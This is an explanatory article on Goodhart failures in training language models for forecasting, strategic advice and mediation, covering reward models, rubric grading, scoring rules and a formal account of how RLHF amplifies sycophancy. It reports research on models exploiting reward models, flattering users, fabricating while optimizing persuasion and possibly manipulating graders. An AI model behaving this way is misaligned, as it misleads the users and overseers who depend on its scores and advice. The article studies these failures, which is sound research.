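# Goodhart failures in training AI for judgment, forecasting and mediation

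## What judgment skills are and why training needs stand-in measures

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI models to raise a score, and the score can rise without the underlying quality improving. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them to write code and prove theorems, where a computer can check the result. People also ask them to judge what is likely to happen, what to do about it and how to settle a disagreement. To train these judgment skills, developers usually have to use a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the quality they want.

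### Three skills and a contrast

Forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event. A typical task is to estimate how likely two governments are to sign a ceasefire before the end of June. The model might read the news, consider how often similar talks have succeeded and answer 20%. It might also give a rationale, which is the written explanation that accompanies a forecast or a piece of advice.

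Strategic advice means recommending a course of action when resources are limited and other people will react. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests LLMs on reallocating a company's resources. Real executives do this within a hierarchy, where people in different roles have different information.

Mediation means helping people who disagree to find something they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this, the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings as votes, shows the group a winning statement, collects written critiques and revises the statement.

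In code and mathematics, by contrast, *RubricHub* (2026) notes that developers can reward a model for passing unit tests (small programs that check whether code does its job) or for reaching the correct solution. They can also use a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof. All of these supply ground truth, a fact that settles whether an answer was good, independent of the opinion of any grader (the person or model that scores the answer).

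In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this verifier's law. Wei lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check correlates tightly with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Judgment tasks tend to lack several of these.

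### Why ground truth is scarce

The most obvious obstacle is delay. The time between making a forecast and learning whether it came true is called its resolution horizon, and it can be years for the questions governments care about. Wei illustrates the same problem with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose but would take years to test for benefits to a population. Training needs a great many scored attempts, and with a ten-year horizon the developer gets no scores for ten years.

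Real situations also happen only once. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says that a model can practise a task well only if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable. A model can try to fix the same software bug a thousand times, but a border dispute happens once, between particular people in a particular year, and the next dispute will differ in ways nobody can fully list.

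Decisions are also hard to judge because nobody sees how the option not taken would have turned out. If a company closes a division and profits rise, they might have risen further had the division stayed open. A simulation can show both outcomes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business that researchers can return to an earlier morning, so that four different continuations share the same past and meet the same random events afterwards. Nobody can do this with a real company or ministry. Without the comparison, people easily fall into outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known.

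Finally, quality partly depends on values. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) opens with a parent who wants a family car. It defines good advice as advice that meets the parent's firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and makes a defensible trade-off among the parent's preferences. A fact-checker can check the facts, but there is no reference answer for the trade-off. This problem is greater in mediation. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, researchers working on a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from one that weighs everyone's preferences equally to one that counts only the most dissenting participant. The same statement can win under one rule and lose under another, and no later event will show which rule was right.

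These obstacles affect the three skills to different degrees. A well-worded forecasting question eventually gets an answer, so the main obstacle is delay. All of the obstacles apply to strategic advice. In mediation, observers can track for years whether an agreement lasts, but whether it was fair still depends on values.

### How training on a score works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good examples are expensive and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

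Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on such comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score new answers, giving higher scores to those people are more likely to prefer. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score leaves these chances unchanged. The scores therefore show how answers compare with each other, but not whether any of them is good enough to act on.

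In the last stage, the language model produces answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score that grows with this drift. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours answers that score high on the proxy. A smaller penalty raises this pressure, and so does generating a thousand answers and keeping the top scorer.

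How well this works depends on what the people comparing answers can check. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the question is who the president of South Africa is, and the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa rather than Jacob Zuma. A rater can look that up, but a rater comparing two plans for entering a new market has to judge from the plans alone.

Developers can replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model that scores answers, and give it a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this setup as a substitute for a right-or-wrong checker in fields that have none. In the version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each criterion has a weight, the judge marks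 each one yes or no, and a formula turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric for a strategy memo might have three criteria: the memo anticipates a competitor's response (weight 5), states the cost of each option (weight 3), and invents figures (weight −2). A memo that anticipates the response, omits the costs and invents no figures earns 5 points for the first criterion and 2 for avoiding the third, out of a possible 10, so its reward is 0.7 whether or not the plan would work.

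Forecasting can be trained without a grader, because later events supply the labels. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) has a model forecast events using only information from before a cutoff date, then rewards it according to what happened.

### Scoring a probability

An outcome reward needs a rule for comparing a probability with an event. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

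Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and hedging down to 50% also gives 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A plausible alternative, penalizing the plain difference instead of its square, is not proper, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) contrasts proper rules with learned proxies such as reward models, because every strictly proper rule has the same ideal answer, the true probability.

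Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a hundred events a 70% chance each, about seventy of them happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who says 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The Brier score penalizes each of these forecasts by 0.25.

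A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport probabilities on the training questions, but it doesn't ensure that those were the right questions to train on.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the Reserve Bank of Australia published *Problems of monetary management: the UK experience* by Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* recounts that Goodhart and a colleague had tried to show that the demand for money was predictable, but the attempt failed amid the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973. Goodhart remarked in the paper that a pattern economists have found in the data is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997.

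Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If a proxy equals the true quality plus random error, whoever selects the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options. Five are each worth $10, and estimates of their value are typically off by $2. The other five each lose $20, and estimates of their value are typically off by $100. Although no estimate is biased, the option with the highest estimate will probably be a losing one. An adviser who ranks a few dull, well-understood plans alongside several wild ones has the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because statistical reasoning can discount a high score for expected noise. If the noise is equal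 across options, the top scorer is still the best choice, though it is less good than its score suggests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so extreme that the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary ones. Among a mediator's ordinary drafts, the one that more people accept may well be the better compromise. But if selection pushes acceptance toward 100%, the winning draft may be so vague that nobody could object to it. *Embedded Agency* notes that this variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

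In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be longer and better, but training for length makes answers longer without making them better. Similarly, careful forecasters may tend to mention historical base rates in their rationales, but a model rewarded for mentioning base rates can learn to insert them after it has chosen its forecast.

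Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different goals. In mediation, this can be one of the parties, who gains by exaggerating if the mediator adds up how strongly each person likes each draft. The model can also be the adversary by manipulating its own grader. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to do this, but warned that later ones might not be.

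Optimizing a crude proxy can still improve a poor adviser, though it can make a good one worse. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, x and y, where the goal is to maximize their total under the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy measures only x, so maximizing it drives x to about 4.25 and y to zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a clear loss if we start with 3 of each good, for a total of 6, but a small gain if we start with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

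### Four proxies for judgment

Developers who train or test judgment skills lean mainly on four proxies:

- Grader scores: the rating that a person, a reward model or an AI judge gives an answer, in place of whether the advice is sound.
- Soon-resolving questions: accuracy on events that settle within days or weeks, in place of accuracy about events years away.
- Satisfaction: whether the user liked the answer, in place of whether it served the user. The characteristic risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes even when it is wrong.
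- Agreement: either endorsement, a participant's rating of how far they accept a mediator's proposed statement, or the agreement rate, the share of disputes or groups that end in an agreement. Both stand in for a settlement that is fair and that the parties keep.

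## The view that weak measures produce convincing but empty advice

Some AI safety researchers expect that training on proxies such as grader scores and user satisfaction will produce advisers that sound better and better while their advice improves little or gets worse. Paul Christiano gave an early statement of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure".

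Christiano imagines trying to convince Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many strategies and keep the ones that work, because each attempt soon shows whether Bob is persuaded. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test reveals the answer. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. He predicts that investors who want to use their profits to affect the world will end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

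None of this requires an AI system with secret aims, a danger that Christiano treats separately, as do later writers. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski complains that models prefer "convincingness over correctness when the two come into conflict". His examples, flawed proofs from the models of early 2025, are out of date because models now write proofs that pass a proof checker, but no such checker exists for advice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, make the most detailed recent case in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents to research AI safety. They argue that even agents with no hidden agenda could produce safety assessments that are compelling and badly wrong.

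### How the argument runs

The argument starts with graders who make systematic errors. Random errors do limited harm because they mostly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but a grader who always prefers the more confident memo gives the model a pattern to learn. Bowkis and colleagues say that vague criteria alone don't cause the problem. People can't easily define what makes a picture contain a bus, but they recognize one reliably. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as a task that people can supervise well. They worry about "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as drawing the right conclusion from a body of research. They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it.

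Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well because of the grader's errors. Suppose graders mark down strategy memos with arithmetic mistakes but can't tell whether a memo's prediction of a rival's response has any basis. After training, the arithmetic is right but the prediction may be as baseless as before, and the reader no longer has the arithmetic mistakes as a warning. Bowkis and colleagues write that the remaining mistakes are "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

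*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment close to Christiano's voting example. Researchers rewarded language models only for how far they shifted a receiver's beliefs, and misaligned behaviour increased substantially. The reward reinforced whatever was associated with larger shifts, honest or not. Some of the models' fabrication could be deception and some hallucination, which fits Christiano's point that the failure doesn't depend on bad intent. The researchers also found that a better-designed reward, combined with guidance on strategy and a stronger starting model, improved both alignment and persuasiveness. Training a persuasive model therefore doesn't have to cause the damage that came from rewarding persuasion alone.

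Meanwhile the score keeps rising, and everyone involved sees progress. A commenter on Demski's post describes a developer who tried an AI tool for building whole applications. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, then lost enthusiasm over the next few hours. The commenter expects later tools to impress people for days and weeks, and eventually months or years, before they notice the flaws.

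Something outside the training process has to reveal the problem, and for some kinds of advice nothing does so in time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. It could fail in AI safety, where the test of a wrong assessment may be the release of a dangerous system. Advice on preventing a war has a similar problem. Christiano expects people to notice failures and improve their proxies for a while, until fixing them becomes too complex for human reasoning. There may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong.

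A second opinion from another AI helps less than one would hope, because agents that share weights, training data or a reward model are likely to share mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Similarly, a minister who consults ten copies of one model gets much less evidence than ten independent advisers would provide.

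Empty advice can also be hard to recognize from a single memo. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina, 2026) reports thousands of simulations in which leading models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable business strategies, whatever the context. Each recommendation might look sensible to the company that received it, and only a comparison across companies shows that it barely depended on the company's situation. But Levina tested finished models, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern came from training on graders' scores or was simply absorbed from business writing.

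### The mathematics of reweighting

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show exactly when optimizing a reward makes a trait more common. They begin with the standard RLHF objective, the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the base model (the model as it was before this stage). If training reaches the best possible solution, the new model is a reweighted version of the old one:

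P_new(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The symbols mean:

- x is the prompt and y is a possible answer.
- P_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_new(y | x) is the probability after training.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- β (beta) is the optimization pressure. The penalty for drifting is multiplied by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.
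- e is the constant 2.718…, so e^(β·r) is a weight that grows quickly with the reward.
- Z(x) is the average weight over the base model's answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now take any trait of an answer that one can express as a number, and call it g. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The formula implies that

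average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, calculated over the base model's answers to the prompt. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. Since Z is always positive, the trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. The trait only has to be more common among the answers that score well, even if the grader isn't meant to reward it and doesn't detect it.

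For a trait that is either present or absent, the change equals p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the share of base answers with the trait, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. When β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance between the trait and the reward, so its direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

### Confident and hedged answers

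Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a set of forecasting questions sound confident and 70% are hedged. The confident answers are right 55% of the time and the hedged ones 65%, so overall accuracy is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 65% = 62%. The grader gives confident answers a reward of 1 and hedged answers a reward of 0.

With β = 2, each confident answer has weight e² ≈ 7.39 and each hedged answer has weight 1. The average weight Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 2.92. The share of confident answers becomes 0.3 × 7.39 / 2.92, or about 76%, and accuracy falls to 0.76 × 55% + 0.24 × 65%, or about 57%. The covariance formula gives the same increase in the share of confident answers, 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.92 ≈ 0.46, from 30% to 76%.

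| β | Confident answers | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 | 62.0% |
| 1 | 54% | 0.54 | 59.6% |
| 2 | 76% | 0.76 | 57.4% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.96 | 55.4% |

The reward more than triples while accuracy falls at every step, so a developer who watches only the reward would miss the decline. But accuracy can't drop below 55% here, however strong the pressure, because the grader's score doesn't depend on which of the confident answers are right. This adviser becomes overconfident and somewhat less accurate, but its advice isn't empty.

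Weak measures lead to empty advice only if accuracy and appeal compete for something limited, such as space in a memo or the effort spent on each answer. Maximizing the proxy then drives whatever it omits to the lowest possible level, as in Neth's example with two goods. In another of Neth's examples, a university department that maximizes its number of publications floods journals with versions of the same paper. The outcome is sure to be worse than the starting point if a condition Neth calls Actual Balance holds. The condition is that some omitted quality is above its minimum today, and that losing it entirely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. A strategic adviser's accuracy plausibly meets this condition, since polish can't make up for analysis unrelated to the facts. However, Neth's result describes only where optimization ends up and doesn't show how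 soon the harm begins.

### Picking the best of several answers

Shapira and colleagues derive a matching result for best-of-N, the method of generating N answers and keeping the top scorer. Let U be the share of the base model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of answer y. If no two answers have exactly the same reward, then

average g after selection − average g before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

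Selection multiplies the probability of each answer by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of answers it outranks. With N = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely and a middling answer (U = 0.5) half as likely. With N = 16, the top answer becomes sixteen times as likely and a middling one is almost never selected. Rewards affect selection only through how they rank the answers.

Many answers tie in the worked example. If the system breaks ties at random, it picks a hedged answer only when all four drafts are hedged, which happens with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The other 76% of its answers are confident, the same share as with β = 2. Choosing among four drafts with a biased grader is enough to lower this adviser's accuracy by almost five percentage points.

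### How bias gets into the reward

Optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the labelers who compare answers. They consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. They average the log-odds over all such pairs to measure the labelers' bias. If the standard reward model can represent the labelers' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward precisely when this measure is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the same holds as long as the bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

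A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when labelers prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong rejections can outweigh a mild general preference. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are such crude flattery that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the flattery, which average about −0.09, so the reward model would score corrections higher on average.

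This bias doesn't have to favour one side of a debate. Labelers may reward agreement with a user who supports a policy and also with a user who opposes it, so balancing the political content of the training data wouldn't remove the problem. Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes. Labelers may like supportive answers, or they may share the user's misconception. If the second matters much, they conjecture, models will become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. (A later section covers experiments on what satisfied users reward.)

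### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to correct mistakes, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar across the reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

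The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different model. Larger values of N made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on prompts where it favoured correction. The direction of the change matched the theory in both groups. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

These results confirm the mechanism, but they are less bleak than the view they support. On most prompts the reward favoured correction, and more optimization helped. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have scored responses higher for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement itself, in which case training could lead to encouraging corrections. The bias could be worse for forecasts and plans that labelers can't check, but the experiment used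 questions with known answers and doesn't test this.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty, λ (lambda), from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing on a prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the base model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. It therefore gives up as little as possible of what the training was for. Since a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, they also describe a version with a single λ for all of them.

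The same formula corrects the worked example, where m₁ is e², m₀ is 1 and β is 2, so λ = 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward of confident answers removes their advantage, so their share stays at 30% and accuracy stays at 62%.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement even when an answer only implies it, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. The developer also needs to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. A developer can look up the answer to a question about muscle and fat, but nobody can look up whether a planned sanctions package will work, so the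 penalty is hardest to use in the cases that worry Christiano most.

### What the argument needs and where it fails

The pessimistic prediction comes true only if the flaw is more common among highly rewarded answers and the optimization is strong enough for this to matter, and either condition can fail.

Confidence could instead be positively correlated with accuracy. If the confident answers in the worked example were right 65% of the time and the hedged ones 55%, the same grader and β would raise accuracy from 58% to about 63%. A preference for confidence does harm only where confidence is a bad guide to accuracy, and that has to be measured for each kind of question. Arbital also credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that choosing the top scorer remains the best strategy when the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two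 dimensions).

Training also has little to amplify when the base model already gives the right answer almost every time. In the formula for present-or-absent traits, the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when almost no answers have the flaw. If only 1% of answers are wrong and wrong answers earn an extra reward of 1, β = 2 raises their share to only about 7%, though the stronger pressure of β = 5 would raise it to 60%. Models are this reliable about capital cities more often than about whether a ceasefire will hold, so the protection is weaker for the judgment skills at issue here.

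Strong optimization can also reverse the effect of mild optimization. Suppose corrections always earn a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 1% are persuasive enough to earn 10. The average reward for agreement is 0.1, so mild optimization reduces sycophancy. At β = 1, though, the average weight is about 221 for agreeing answers and 2.7 for corrections, so training strongly increases sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite reversal, in which strong optimization favors rare but excellent corrections. A developer who checks a lightly trained model can't assume that further training will continue the trend, which is partly why it is hard to know when to stop.

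One commenter on Demski's post raises a more general objection, that an AI that produces slop, meaning plausible but low-quality work, is just an AI that doesn't work very well. If its strategic advice is empty, its ideas for building better AI should be empty too, so it shouldn't become powerful. One reply is that developers can quickly test whether such an idea improves a model today, but can't quickly test its long-term effects. Training can therefore make a model very good at whatever gets fast feedback while its long-range advice remains merely convincing. Which side is right depends on how far skill learned from fast feedback carries over to questions without it.

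## The view that imperfect measures still teach real skill or can be repaired

Many researchers accept that graders make systematic errors but doubt that these errors must ruin an AI's advice. Some want to train models on real events instead of graders' opinions. Others point out that human advisers also learn from poor feedback, so a flawed AI adviser could still be an improvement. Some also hope that developers will find and fix the worst faults in their measures.

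### Training on real events

Forecasts can be scored against real events, so a model can't earn a good score with a persuasive rationale alone. If it gives a ceasefire a 90% chance and the talks collapse, it gets a bad score. The news also provides new outcomes to score against every day. In *Future-as-Label*, published in January 2026, Turtel and colleagues argue that rewards based on real outcomes can extend the success of training in code and mathematics to open-ended questions about the world.

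They trained Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next in areas such as politics and business. The model could read only articles from before the cutoff, a restriction called causal masking. The events happened after its original training data ended, so it couldn't remember the answers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and decided whether each event had happened. This second model never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't learn to persuade it.

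The reward was the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The model produced four forecasts for each event, reasoning separately each time. The algorithm then subtracted the average of the four scores from each one and made the reasoning behind forecasts with above-average scores more likely. If the forecasts are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, for example, the 90% forecast scores 0.37 above the average if the event happens and 1.07 below it if the event doesn't. In this group, training therefore favours the 90% forecast only if such events happen more than about 74% of the time.

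After training on 5,120 questions, the model was tested on 500 newer questions generated the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. In the table, lower numbers are better in every column, and calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
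|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts from it | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained for forecasting | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters, but before training it was barely better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Metaculus has found that about 70% of its questions resolve to no. If the test questions had the same mix, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, matching the larger model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most proposed events don't happen, but the trained model's score of 0.179 is too good for that to explain all of it.

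Outcome rewards can also change how a model gathers evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a small model search the web while it trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and the model made 2.25 search attempts per forecast instead of 3.8. It ranked ahead of the four frontier models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5.

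Training a forecaster on real outcomes still leaves room for Goodhart failures. If the model that checks outcomes tends to answer no when news coverage is thin, the forecaster can learn to predict no in those cases. *AlphaBet* (2026) warns that a training algorithm can undo the incentive a proper scoring rule gives to forecast honestly. The larger limitation is that the forecasts in *Future-as-Label* looked ahead only days to several weeks, so the results don't show how the same training would affect forecasts about the next decade.

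In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed a way to handle questions whose answers aren't available. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether one would accept the same argument if the political parties were reversed. They would measure which rules make an AI more accurate on questions with available answers, then apply those rules to the rest. Shulman wants the set of rules to be small, so that nobody can hide preferred conclusions in it. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until the AI fails.

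Shulman thinks it is difficult to train directly on long-range events because there has been only one history. The careers of a million workers provide many fairly independent outcomes, but a recession affects all of them at once. A model that learns from the 2008 recession has also learned something about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about them no longer test it fairly. Developers could use the few large events to check a forecaster, but they can't generate millions more to train it.

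### Human advisers learn from poor feedback too

A foreign policy adviser may wait years to learn whether a recommendation worked. Meanwhile, the adviser's career depends on the opinions of colleagues, officials and journalists. The adviser may learn little even from a clear result. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq reacted when the predicted weapons of mass destruction were not found. Some still expected the weapons to turn up, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal had been the right mistake to make.

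Tetlock spent two decades asking political experts for forecasts and scoring the answers. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. On those questions their Brier score was no better than if they had answered 50% every time. The experts had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its benefit to their score.

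The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". Figures from the book, quoted by Stafforini, show that experts who weighed both sides of a question tended to be less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Both correlations are moderate, since 1 would be a perfect match. Tetlock thinks the causes run both ways, since the media seek out confident experts and confident experts seek attention. He gives the example of a television producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks the status quo will probably continue.

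The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider too easy. Tetlock's results therefore show experts' overconfidence about controversial matters but understate how much experts know overall. The objection matters less for a comparison of strategic advisers, because governments mostly need advice on disputed questions.

If AI only has to beat these experts at short-range forecasting, it has probably done so already. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. But Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026)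 compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time. The professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain, down from about 20 points a year earlier. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less.

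Neither comparison tested government advisers, who do more than forecast. Tetlock himself says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A minister also needs conditional forecasts, such as how a sanctions package would change the chance of a ceasefire. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these among the questions on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters will perform.

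Still, Shulman argues that AI answers to disputed questions could remain inaccurate in absolute terms and be far better than what governments have now. For example, if the most reasonable estimate is 70%, people with a political stake may act as though it were 100% or 0%. An adviser that reliably said 70% would improve the decision, even if it couldn't predict far into the future.

But Tetlock's findings on fame also support the pessimists. Television audiences and producers acted as graders who rewarded confidence, and the experts they favoured were worse forecasters. That selection was weak and slow compared with training, which can apply the same preference to millions of answers. The comparison is therefore reassuring only if developers avoid training AI advisers on the kind of approval that makes pundits famous.

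The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts direct human evaluation as a natural starting point, since people already recognize good research this way. But he notes that, beyond the finished work, people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and that this evidence is harder to get about an AI. Ordinary checks might then be good enough for a colleague's memo but too weak for the work of a model that has learned what graders overlook.

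### Repairing the measure

Carlsmith gives an economic reason to expect better measures. Companies want AI to design products and devise business strategies, which also lack quick, reliable scores, and methods developed for these tasks could carry over to AI safety. He warns that the methods may arrive too late, and that a bad assessment of a dangerous AI system would be harder to recover from than a bad product plan.

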